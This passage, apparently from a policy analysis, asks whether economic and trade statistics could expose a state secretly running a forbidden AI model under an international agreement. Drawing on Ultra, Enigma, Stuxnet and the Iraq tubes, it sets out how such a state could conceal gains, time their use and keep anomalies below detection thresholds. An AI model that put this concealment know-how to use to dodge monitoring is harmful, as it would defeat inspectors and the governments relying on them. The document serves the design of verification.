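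Large gaps between honestly kept records are therefore normal. The European Union recorded a trade deficit with China of roughly $410 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *China trade surplus tops $1 trillion for second straight year* (2026). China's figures show a surplus with the EU of just over $310 billion for the first ten months of 2026, about $370 billion annualized, even though its exports to the EU had grown by 17% in the meantime.

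*Bilateral trade asymmetries*, a study of 15 Asia-Pacific economies, cites a rule of thumb that a discrepancy of up to 20% is acceptable. Suppose a hidden AI raises a country's battery exports from $800 million to $1 billion, but the government still reports $800 million. With freight at 6%, its trading partners record imports of $1.06 billion, and the inspector subtracts the freight to get the true figure of $1 billion. The missing $200 million is 20% of that figure, just within the rule's limit. The gap would be more suspicious if it had been close to zero for the previous ten years.

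Ships, the example used so far for a hidden AI in industry, are an awkward case for export data. A Greek owner may register a new Korean-built ship in Liberia without it ever passing through customs there.

### When a treaty makes both sides report

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, already requires states to report trade in listed goods to an inspectorate. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have lawful uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. The Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities.

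Each year, states declare how much of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical they traded with each partner. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compares the two sides' declarations and counts a discrepancy only if they differ by more than 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals, or by more than a threshold between one kilogram and one tonne for Schedule 2. The latest figures come from OPCW (2025), and those for 2019 from the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022).

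| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the threshold | With a discrepancy | States involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 (71%) | 92 |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 (70%) | 89 |

The causes are mostly clerical. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) describes drafting errors as among the most frequent causes. Officials enter litres instead of kilograms, or write "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries. Some name the wrong chemical or report the weight of a whole mixture instead of the chemical in it. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years.

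National rules also differ. In one of the OPCW's examples, the exporting state counts any mixture with more than 10% of a chemical and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importing state counts only mixtures above 30% and declares 21 tonnes. Britain applies no minimum quantity to Schedule 2 and 3 declarations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Discrepancies also arise when officials name a transit country as the destination, or when goods pass through a free port without its government's knowledge.

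The states themselves supply these explanations, and a state that had diverted chemicals to a weapons programme would be unlikely to admit it. Still, errors in declarations are common even at sites that inspectors can visit. The OPCW made 200 industry inspections in 2024, and after 108 of them it recommended that the state add information to its declarations.

With a base rate of 70%, a discrepancy is very weak evidence of cheating. Even if every diverted shipment produced one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4. The comparison is also slow, since the figures for 2023 did not appear until November 2025.

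Schedule 1 chemicals show that better reporting is possible. States must notify the OPCW before each shipment instead of adding up a year's trade afterwards. The sending and receiving states both declared 28 of the 29 transfers in 2023. This method is practical for 29 shipments, but it would hardly be practical for every container of batteries.

### China's surge in cars, batteries and solar panels

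China's recent exports have grown fast enough to interest an inspector. Exame's *China amplia presença global com alta de 140% nas exportações* (2026) reports that China exported 3.37 million electric passenger vehicles, including hybrids and buses, in the first eleven months of 2025, 64% more than a year earlier. Battery exports rose by roughly a quarter in value in 2025. Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s trade surplus tops $1 trillion as exports surge* (2026) reports that exports of all goods in October 2026 were 35.2% higher in dollars than a year before, and exports of passenger cars of all kinds were up 68.2%.

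The 64% rise in electric car exports is less unusual than it looks, because their growth varies widely from year to year. By the narrower count of China's car manufacturers' association, which leaves out ordinary hybrids, exports grew by about 120% in 2022, 78% in 2023 and 7% in 2024.

The 2025 gain may also come entirely from lower prices. The value of electric vehicle exports rose by 42%, much less than the number exported, so the average price fell by about 13%, to roughly $18,200. If σ is 3.4, within the usual range of estimates for cars, that price cut alone would raise sales by 63%. But the average partly reflects a change in what China sold. Exame reports that in November 2025 the average price of exported plug-in hybrids was 24% lower than a year earlier, while that of fully electric cars was 6% higher.

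China's domestic car sales fell by 27.3% in October 2026. Total sales, including exports, could have grown that month only if exports had made up more than 29% of sales a year earlier. Their share was probably nearer a fifth, so manufacturers probably sold fewer cars overall even though they sold more abroad. Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Daily Sabah that overcapacity, excess savings and weak demand at home were leading China to ship its goods abroad.

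Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2024 that China had given its electric car industry about $231 billion of support since 2009. The European Commission investigated the subsidies and added duties of 17% for BYD and 35.3% for SAIC, which it found had not cooperated. Its investigators sent companies questionnaires and visited factories, and learned far more about costs than customs figures could have shown.

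Tax and trade rules can also create sudden jumps in exports. China ended its export tax rebate on solar panels in April 2026 and scheduled the end of the rebate on batteries for January 2027, so manufacturers had a reason to ship before each date. Hürriyet Daily News expects carmakers to ship hybrids to the EU early, before planned export limits take effect.

**Scale.** The cost of solar panels and batteries has fallen by roughly a fifth each time total past production has doubled. By 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every stage of solar panel manufacturing. In 2024 it exported about 13% more panels, measured by generating capacity, but earned about a third less from solar exports, and several of its largest manufacturers lost money.

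China's exports grew 28.7% in yuan in October, according to *China's foreign trade rises 20% in first 10 months of 2026* (2026) in Global Times, a state-owned newspaper. Growth was higher in dollars, at 35.2%, because the yuan had gained about 5% against the dollar (1.352 ÷ 1.287 ≈ 1.05). A stronger yuan makes Chinese goods more expensive abroad, so it cannot explain why foreigners bought more. Falling prices in China had the opposite effect in 2025, according to TRT World's *China’s trade surplus blows past $1T as export surge masks US slump*.

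**Automation.** Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined.

AI accounts for part of the 2026 surge, but mainly because customers abroad are building data centres. The value of chip exports rose 137.1% in October. Dave Chia of Moody's Analytics told Daily Sabah that a slowdown in AI would bring lower chip prices and smaller shipments, so some of the increase probably reflects high prices rather than more chips.

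### What would be left for a hidden AI to explain

The competing explanations lead an inspector to expect different combinations of prices, profits and home sales.

| Cause | Export price in dollars | Manufacturers' profits | Sales at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand at home | Falls | Fall | Fall |
| Subsidy | Falls | Hold up | Rise, if the subsidy covers them |
| Weaker currency | Falls | Rise | Little change |
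| Scale or robots | Falls | Hold up or rise | Rise |
| Hidden AI | Falls | Hold up or rise | Rise |

China's cars in October 2026 fit the first row on prices and home sales. Its solar panels in 2024 fit that row on prices and profits but not on home sales, because China installed a record amount of solar capacity that year. Manufacturers had built more factories than even a growing home market could keep busy. Neither case needs a hidden AI to explain it. Even a much better fit with the last row would leave scale and robots as possible causes, because the last two rows are identical.

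To separate them, the inspector could estimate how far costs should have fallen from experience alone. Suppose a battery industry's total past production grows by 40% a year, which makes about 2.4 doublings in five years. If costs fall by 15% with each doubling, they end at 67% of their starting level. If they fall by 20%, they end at 58%. Nobody knows the rate precisely, so a hidden AI that cut costs by a further 14% could look like a slightly steeper learning curve. A further cut of 25% would stand out, unless new robots could explain it.

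Robot purchases also leave a record, because factories often buy robots from abroad and customs services in the suppliers' countries record the sales. The most suspicious pattern would therefore be rapidly falling costs with healthy profits, growing domestic sales and little new equipment. This would be especially suspicious in several unrelated industries at once, because experience in making batteries does not help a company make surgical instruments. But all of these industries might have bought the same lawful planning software, which customs records would not show either.

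### Why exports are a poor place to look for research and software

Research is a small part of the price of most manufactured goods. If research and design make up 5% of a battery's price and a secret model does that work at half the cost, the battery becomes 2.5% cheaper. Freight and insurance alone can make two countries' records of the same trade differ by more than that. A better battery would be easier to detect, because it would sell more than its price predicts, but only after someone had built the factory to make it.

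Export values also include work done in other countries. In 2010 the economists Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert traced the parts of an iPhone assembled in China. The phone was exported at $179, of which Chinese workers and firms had added $6.50. A country can therefore start exporting advanced products because a foreign company has opened an assembly plant there. China's imports rose 41.6% in October 2026, faster than its exports, partly because oil shipments from the Persian Gulf had recovered.

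Software doesn't pass through customs, so statisticians estimate trade in it, as in other services, largely from surveys of businesses. They can't check those estimates against another country's customs records, as they can with goods. Companies can also record the income in whichever country they hold the rights, as happened in Ireland in 2015. If a secret model wrote excellent accounting software for a Chinese company, and the company sold it through a subsidiary in Singapore, the customers' countries might record the payments as imports from Singapore.

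## Could a state use the advantage without showing it?

Exports, patents and output figures can reveal a hidden AI only if the state uses it enough to change them. A state that fears discovery can use the AI less. Each use brings some of the benefit the state broke the agreement to get, but also gives outsiders something to notice.

### When to spend a secret

A state with an undeclared AI capability would face a choice that governments have faced with other secrets. Using the secret usually risks revealing it, so its owner must decide whether to use it now or keep it for something more important. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats cracked codes, double agents, spies and new weapons as examples of this one problem. In 1927, British ministers quoted deciphered Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and the Soviet Union replaced its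 ciphers.

He answers that the owner should wait until the stakes reach a threshold and then act. He illustrates the rule with a die. The values he gives fit a game in which a player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop after any roll to collect $3 for each spot showing. Stopping after the first roll brings $7 on average. Waiting for a three or better brings $8.25, the highest average possible. A player who waits for a six loses $3 on average, because the rolls cost more than the six is worth.

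Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later adapted the model to secret ways into a rival's computers. Their version uses two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that the secret survives a year in which its owner uses it, and persistence (P) is the chance that it survives a year in which the owner does not. If the owner acts whenever the stakes reach the threshold, the secret is worth:

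V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, G is the average gain when they do, and w is the value today of a gain of 1 a year from now. Suppose w is 0.9, P is 0.8, S is 0.1, and the stakes each year equal the roll of a die. Using the secret every year is worth 3.85, and waiting for a three or higher is worth 4.29, or 11% more. If the stakes instead double with each face, from 1 to 32, the owner should wait for 16 or 32, which is worth 42% more than using the secret every year.

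When the stakes never change, Axelrod and Iliev find that the owner should use the secret at once and for as long as possible. Economic gains are close to this case, since a more efficient shipyard is worth about as much this year as next. A state that broke the agreement to get richer would have little reason to wait, and its economic figures might show the gains. A state that wanted an advantage in a war or a diplomatic crisis would do better to hold the model back, and its figures could look ordinary for years. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low.

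Economic power can also be used too early. In September 2010 China, which supplied 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, stopped shipping them after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler. Japan released him within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, and Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for a more important dispute. A state that used a secret model to take over a foreign market would run a similar risk, because its customers might look for other suppliers even if nobody suspected an AI.

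### Which secrets states display

A state can sometimes gain more by revealing a secret capability than by hiding it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that a state in a long peacetime rivalry is more likely to reveal a military capability that depends on secrecy if others could duplicate the capability and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples of a state concealing a capability and revealing one. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military command. The Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily if it had learned of them, so the Americans had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet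 air defence radio. This risked little because the interception method was not unique and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to be slow to change their procedures.

By this reasoning a state would hide a forbidden AI. It would have the only such model as long as other states kept to the agreement, and if they found out, they could impose sanctions or train models of their own. But a secret model still works after it is discovered, whereas a cracked code loses its value when the enemy changes the cipher. Discovery would end rivals' restraint, and a state strong enough not to need that restraint might stop hiding the model, or announce it to deter an attack.

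A state could also show the effect of its advantage while hiding the cause. Green and Long write that the United States let the Soviet Union learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter the aircraft. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach to military planners generally. The economic equivalent would be a shipyard that openly builds ships faster but credits a new dock instead of AI.

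### How Britain used Ultra

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from deciphered enemy messages, many of them encrypted on the German Enigma machine. Its use in the Second World War is the best-known case of a government using a secret for years while hiding the cause of its successes.

The British tried to make each success appear to have another source. Before attacking supply ships bound for North Africa, they sent aircraft or submarines to places where the enemy would notice them. They also searched other areas, so that their own crews would not wonder why one patrol always found the ships. The Germans and Italians came to suspect that the Allies had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean, when they had 25.

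Because of these precautions, the British missed some opportunities. In the Atlantic, they often waited to attack a U-boat (German submarine) they had located until they had a cover story. Once, five ships left Naples with urgent supplies, and there was no time to send a search aircraft first. Churchill approved the attack anyway, and Allied forces sank all five. The British then sent a radio message congratulating a fictitious spy in Naples.

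Axelrod notes that historians dispute the popular story that Churchill let the Germans bomb Coventry in November 1940 to protect Ultra. The timing also counts against it, because the deciphered messages warned of a raid but did not identify the city, which the British learned from German radio beams only late on the afternoon of the raid.

### Why German inquiries cleared the cipher

Admiral Karl Dönitz, the U-boat commander, noticed by September 1941 that Allied convoys were avoiding his patrol lines. Later that month a British submarine appeared at a remote refuelling point off the Cape Verde Islands. Dönitz told the Naval War Staff that either the British had compromised the ciphers or someone had committed treason. By October the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after the Germans sent them.

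The staff delivered its report on 24 October. A Naval Submarine League digest of the historian Timothy Mulligan's study of the inquiry describes the four cases the staff examined.

| Suspicious event | The staff's explanation |
|---|---|
| A British message of 6 September listed U-boats in the southern Atlantic before they had arrived | They had used their radios near Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way |
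| A British submarine appeared at the refuelling point | One submarine was probably scouting, since a trap would have needed more |
| The British captured a supply ship and a U-boat, perhaps with an Enigma machine | The crews had had time to destroy the most important code books |
| A British shipping order seemed to reflect the U-boats' patrol areas | Sightings, air patrols and radio direction-finding could have supplied the information |

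Each explanation was reasonable, but the staff judged the events one at a time. Suppose each event was twice as likely if the British were reading the cipher as if they were not. One such event would be weak evidence, but four independent events would have a combined likelihood ratio of 16. The true figure would be lower, because the staff had picked the most suspicious events from a long campaign and because good direction-finding could explain several of them at once.

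The ordinary explanations were also partly true. British direction-finding was excellent, and by 1943 new Allied radar could detect a U-boat on the surface at night. After the war, a former U-boat commander using the German naval archives still attributed the defeat mainly to radar. An inspector would face the same difficulty if a lawful AI produced part of a state's gain and a forbidden one produced the rest.

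The German navy kept trusting Enigma even as the evidence against it grew stronger. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly secret article from the US National Security Agency, reports that for part of August 1943 Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous. That month an agent in the US Navy Department told German intelligence that the Americans were reading the U-boats' orders. The navy blamed radar and treason. It apparently did not know that in 1939 the German army had found proof in captured documents that Poland had read Enigma messages before the war. Secrecy rules kept the clues in separate offices, and signals officers were investigating their own ciphers.

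The Allies handled a similar question better. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, they examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and replaced it in June.

Ultra shows that a government can hide the cause of its successes from an alert enemy for years. Writers remember it because it succeeded, so it does not show how often such attempts work. Meyer doubts that Allied secrecy rules deserve the credit, and argues that a few more German interrogations of captured Poles might have exposed the secret.

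### How much output ordinary variation would hide

The British needed a cover story for each sinking because a lost ship is a single event that the enemy would try to explain. A state would not need one for extra economic output that was small compared with the usual variation in growth.

Extra growth that just reaches the alarm level of the detection formula, 1.645 × s/√T points a year, has an even chance of escaping. Multiplying by T, the number of years, gives the extra output that has built up by the last year:

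hidden output = 1.645 × s × √T

The table below gives the results for s = 1.5. The last column is for a more cautious state that accepts a one-in-five chance of triggering an alarm. An innocent state would still have a one-in-twenty chance of triggering one.

| Years | Extra growth a year (even chance) | Extra output by the last year (even chance) | Extra output by the last year (one-in-five chance) |
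|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 2.5% of GDP | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1.2 points | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 0.8 points | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| 16 | 0.6 points | 9.9% | 4.8% |

In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, 4.9% is about $1.5 trillion. The total gain over the four years would be about 12% of one year's GDP.

Few states with a hidden AI would gain enough output from it to exceed the four-year limit. The 100,000 hidden chips in the earlier example added 0.4% to output, a twelfth of that limit, so the state could use the model as much as it liked without noticeably changing national growth. A million chips at the same rate would add about 4%, still below the limit.

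An inspector with less information would miss more. Estimating the baseline from 20 earlier years would raise the four-year limit from 4.9% to 5.4%. Using the stricter threshold for 200 series would raise it to 10.4%. But an inspector who repeated the test every year would have several chances to catch the state.

The state would have less room to hide a gain in the figures for a single industry. Suppose a secret model could make the shipyards 25% more productive over five years, and their productivity growth normally varies by 4.5 points a year. A gain of 16.6% (1.645 × 4.5 × √5) would have an even chance of escaping detection. To keep those odds, the government would have to give up about a third of the possible gain or use the model in other industries too, which would bring more people into the secret.

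### Uses that need no visible result

The value of some uses depends on outsiders seeing the result, and the value of others does not.

| Use of the hidden AI | Must outsiders see the result? |
|---|---|
| Selling cheaper batteries or ships abroad | Yes, because customers have to receive them |
| Selling a new drug abroad | Yes, because foreign regulators study the trial data |
| Deterring an attack | Yes, because the rival has to believe in the capability |
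| Reading a rival's messages or preparing for negotiations | No, and revealing it could end the advantage |
| Designing weapons for a future war | Not before the war, though tests and factories may be visible |
| Building better AI | No |

The uses in the last three rows would hardly affect economic statistics. They include the uses with the most uneven stakes, for which waiting is the better choice under the threshold model.

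Sabotage falls between the two groups, because the victim sees the damage but may not recognise its cause. Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, sped up some uranium centrifuges in short bursts and kept the change off the control panel. According to Axelrod and Iliev, it escaped detection for 17 months and disabled about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges, which probably delayed the programme by about six months. The operation was discovered because the worm spread further than its designers intended.

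### What concealment costs

People use a tool poorly if they know little about it. Holmes warns that a weapon kept entirely secret may perform badly in action because its users have never practised with it. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players know only that the secret weapons are supposed to work. One participant called the weapons "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a weapon cannot build their plans around it.

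Ultra had this drawback too. Arthur Harris, who led the bombing of Germany, received some information from Enigma messages without being told the source. The historian Frederick Taylor argues that Harris therefore did not realise how well-founded his orders to bomb oil plants were, and he regarded them as a distraction. A shipyard manager who received an excellent schedule with no explanation might also ignore it. If he followed it, he could not give the model feedback on which parts had failed.

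A secret model might also be weaker than a public one. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that developers may need many customers to train powerful models, and notes that public products make it easier to hire staff and attract investors. A government can replace investors' money more easily than it can replace customers.

The strongest objection to the idea that a state could hide its advantage is that many gains require wide use, which lets more people learn the secret. If a model brings the same gain every year until someone exposes it, the formula from Axelrod and Iliev values continuous use at 1 ÷ (1 − wS) years of gains. With w at 0.9, continuous use is worth at most ten years of gains, and only if nobody ever exposes it. The table shows the value for two invented rates at which each person who knows the secret might reveal it, assuming that people act independently.

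| People who know | 1 in 1,000 reveals it each year | 1 in 100,000 reveals it each year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 years of gains | 9.9 years |
| 1,000 | 1.5 years | 9.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.0 year | 5.4 years |

At the higher rate, a government would choose a use that needs 10,000 people over one that needs 100 only if the yearly benefit were more than 5.4 times as large. At the lower rate, the threshold is 1.8 times. The calculation overstates the value of secrecy for a state that could keep using the model after its exposure.

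Ultra suggests that the rate of leaks can be very low. Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, employed roughly 10,000 people, and thousands more worked on enemy ciphers in the United States, yet the public learned of Ultra only in the 1970s. But most of the staff supported the war they were fighting, and the secret still reached foreign governments. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, told the Soviet Union, and the Germans received an agent's report from Washington but did not act on it decisively.

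*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* responds to the objection that too many people would know by arguing that AI workers could replace most of them. This is most convincing for research, which a small team could direct. A shipyard would still need thousands of people to weld the steel, and they would see how fast the ships were being built even if they didn't know an AI had written the schedule.

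## When is an anomaly strong enough, and early enough, to act on?

Suppose foreign analysts notice that a country's shipyards have become far more productive than new docks and past trends can explain. Their government must decide whether to act and risk accusing an innocent country, or wait and risk letting a guilty one build on its advantage.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives an example of each error. In the first, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. In the second, American spies miss a powerful new model design. The essay is about a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states deter one another from racing towards superhuman AI by threatening to sabotage the projects. Under that proposal, a false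 alarm could start a war. An agreement with inspectors allows milder responses, some of which need much less evidence.

### How far one anomaly moves the odds

Bayes' rule combines a new observation with an earlier estimate:

chance of a hidden AI, given the anomaly = (prior × H) ÷ (prior × H + (1 − prior) × N)

The prior is the chance that the analysts gave to a hidden AI before they saw the shipyard figures. H is how often such an anomaly appears when a hidden AI exists, and N is its base rate. Suppose the prior is 5%, H is 30% and N is 10%. The result is:

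(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.015 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 14%

Counting countries gives the same answer. Of 1,000 countries like this one, 50 would have a hidden AI, and 15 of those would show the anomaly. Of the 950 without one, 95 would also show the anomaly. Only 15 of the 110 countries with the anomaly would therefore have a hidden AI.

Now suppose an engineer from the shipyards tells a foreign embassy about the model, and that such a report is 20 times as likely if the model exists as if it does not. After the anomaly, the odds of a hidden AI are 3 to 19. The report multiplies those odds by 20, giving 60 to 19, or a 76% chance. Most of the increase comes from the engineer's report, which would have raised the chance from 5% to 51% even without the anomaly.

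The answer also depends on the prior, which different governments will set differently.

| Prior | After the anomaly | After the anomaly and the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 38% |
| 5% | 14% | 76% |
| 20% | 43% | 94% |

An ally that starts at a 1% probability and a rival that starts at 20% could read the same evidence correctly and still disagree about whether to act. They would be closer to agreement if they had settled the values of H and N before anyone raised an alarm.

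The multiplication is valid only if an innocent cause of one finding would not also produce the other. A jump in the shipyards' exports would add almost no evidence beyond a jump in their productivity, because a new dock would cause both. The engineer's report does add evidence, because a new dock would not lead an engineer to report a secret model.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, and obtained samples from a shipment that foreign authorities had seized. According to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a US presidential commission, the CIA thought the tubes were for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while the Department of Energy, which had the most nuclear expertise, thought rockets were more likely.

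In October 2002 a joint estimate by the agencies stated with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and most of them considered the tubes compelling evidence. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had not tried to rebuild the programme since 1991, and that the best explanation for the tubes was that they were meant for 81-millimetre rockets.

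Analysts erred largely by neglecting N. They asked whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and every agency agreed that they could. But in 1996 Iraq had told international inspectors about a rocket made from tubes of the same alloy and exactly the same dimensions. Iraq had a use for such tubes whether or not it had a nuclear programme, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

The agencies could have checked this. Army experts advised that the tubes were poor material for rockets without knowing the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The agencies also treated the price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Department of Energy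 $19.27 for a less precise version.

Analysts then discounted the evidence against their view. Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, and the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was not evidence either way. The analysts had reason to be suspicious, because in 1991 they had discovered that Iraq had hidden a much larger nuclear programme than anyone expected. But according to *Case Study*, they ended up with a theory "that almost could not be disproved".

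The public heard little of the disagreement at first. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, reported that senior officials spoke in September 2002 as if nobody opposed their view of the tubes (ISIS, 2003). After the institute revealed the opposition, the administration admitted it existed but tried to discredit the experts who disagreed.

An inspector studying a suspicious gain at a shipyard could make each of these mistakes. A hidden AI could explain the gain, just as centrifuges could explain the tubes. The government might credit a new dock, but that could be a cover story, like those that protected Ultra. The inspector should therefore check whether the dock exists and how often shipyards with new docks improve by this much.

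### Quieter submarines

The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair began with a similar puzzle, but here a real violation explained part of it. From the late 1970s, the US Navy found new Soviet submarines harder to hear. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, delivered computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, with controllers supplied by the Norwegian arms manufacturer Kongsberg. The machines could cut large propellers very precisely, which makes the propellers quieter, and Western export rules prohibited the sale.

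The quieter submarines alone could not have exposed the sale, because some had become quieter before the machines arrived and the quieting had other causes. Soviet engineers had improved how they mounted machinery inside the hull, and John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for Moscow until 1985, had helped the Soviet navy learn how easily the Americans could track its boats.

The proof came from Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal. In December 1985 he wrote to CoCom, the Paris committee through which Western countries and Japan coordinated export controls, and described the machines, the buyer and the Norwegian controllers. Officials could check his account against contracts and licence applications, in which Toshiba Machine had described a simpler model.

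Even so, the first inquiry failed because Japan's trade ministry asked the company about the sale and accepted its denial. Japanese police arrested two of the company's executives only in May 1987, after the United States had pressed the case with more evidence. The US Congress later barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, but the Soviet Union kept the machines.

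An informant's claims do not always justify a likelihood ratio of 20. *Case Study* reports that almost all American intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who made it up. CIA analysts trusted him too much because his story matched what they already believed. Kumagai's claims were better evidence because investigators could compare them with documents he did not control.

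### Responses in proportion to the evidence

A government does not need to be sure before it responds. If p is the chance of a hidden AI, a response is worthwhile when:

p × benefit if the state is guilty > (1 − p) × harm if it is innocent

If the probability of an undeclared capability is 14%, a response is worthwhile only if its benefit would be more than about six times the harm to an innocent state. At 76%, a response can be worthwhile even if that harm would be three times the benefit.

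Baker and colleagues list five responses to ambiguous findings, in order of severity. Their list is meant for all kinds of evidence, so the last column applies it to an economic anomaly with no other supporting evidence.

| Response | What happens | Could an anomaly alone justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The state explains the finding, for example to a standing commission of experts | Yes |
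| Focused investigation | Inspectors spend more time on one organisation, site or group of employees | Sometimes, if the state cannot explain the gain |
| More intrusive verification | Inspectors see information that normally stays confidential, in the extreme case computer code | No |
| Precautionary pause | The state turns off some or all of its AI computers while inspectors investigate | No |
| Partial penalty or threat | Other states impose a reduced penalty, or a full one with some probability | No |

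**Clarification.** Asking a government to explain an anomaly takes little effort, and the answer is evidence. Suppose a government with no hidden AI can document an ordinary cause 80% of the time, and one with a hidden AI can produce a convincing cover story 30% of the time. A failure to explain is then 3.5 times as likely from a government hiding an AI (70% versus 20%), and it raises the probability of a hidden AI from 14% to 36%. A convincing explanation lowers it to 6%, about where it stood before the anomaly.

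Guilty states sometimes give false explanations and stick to them for years. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow an early-warning radar. The United States raised it in the two countries' commission for such questions, and the Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989. Innocent states can also fail to explain an anomaly, as Ireland did when confidentiality rules bound its statisticians.

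Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as they do under nuclear agreements, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Making refusal a violation is safer for economic anomalies, because the parties can punish it without having to conclude that a hidden AI exists. In Iraq, the similar inference from non-cooperation to hidden weapons was wrong.

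**Investigation.** A 36% chance of a hidden AI easily justifies a focused investigation. Inspectors could interview more of the shipyards' engineers or look for undeclared chips near the yards. Baker and colleagues add that the expense of an investigation gives states a reason to keep careful records.

Inspections cost money, and Daley warns that the access that reassures one side can also expose the other side's secrets. Inspections prompted by an economic anomaly increase this risk because they target a country's most successful industry, whose methods the inspectors' governments would most like to copy. A rival could exaggerate a suspicion to get inside. To limit the exposure, Daley wants monitoring systems that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected state verify what the inspectors collected and kept.

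A pause has a high economic cost, and it assures inspectors only that no violation is continuing on declared computers, because a model at a hidden site would keep running. A pause would therefore do the most harm to an innocent state and the least to a state with a hidden model, which is the kind of violator that economic evidence is supposed to catch.

A partial penalty is meant to stop a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. It works badly when anomalies are common without a hidden AI. With the earlier figures, breaking the agreement raises the chance of an anomaly from 10% to 30%. If every anomaly brought a penalty, a state that broke the agreement would be only 20 percentage points more likely to be penalized than one that obeyed. To deter cheating, the penalty would have to be five times the gain from it, and each innocent state would lose half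 of that gain on average.

Daley recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or the loss of access to one another's markets. He also argues that no technical measurement can settle how much uncertainty is acceptable. Opponents of an agreement may insist on a standard that no evidence could meet, while its supporters may accept too much uncertainty.

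### How quickly a lead could become permanent

These steps take time. The Toshiba Machine arrests came about 17 months after Kumagai's letter, and the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years. Whether such delays matter depends on how fast the advantage grows. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models two rival economies that use artificial general intelligence able to replace any human worker. One economy starts ahead, and Sytsma calls its advantage decisive if the lead then widens by itself.

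He tracks the gaps between the two economies in the quality of their AI, the amount of it they deploy, their computing hardware and their income. Leaving out hardware limits, the core of the model is:

yearly change in quality gap = a × quality gap + b × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = c × quality gap − d × deployment gap

The model produces an intelligence explosion if a is positive, and the rival catches up by learning and imitation if a is negative. If a is −0.14 and there are no other effects, the quality gap halves in about five years. b measures how much a country learns from using AI, c how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and d how fast the rival catches up in deployment.

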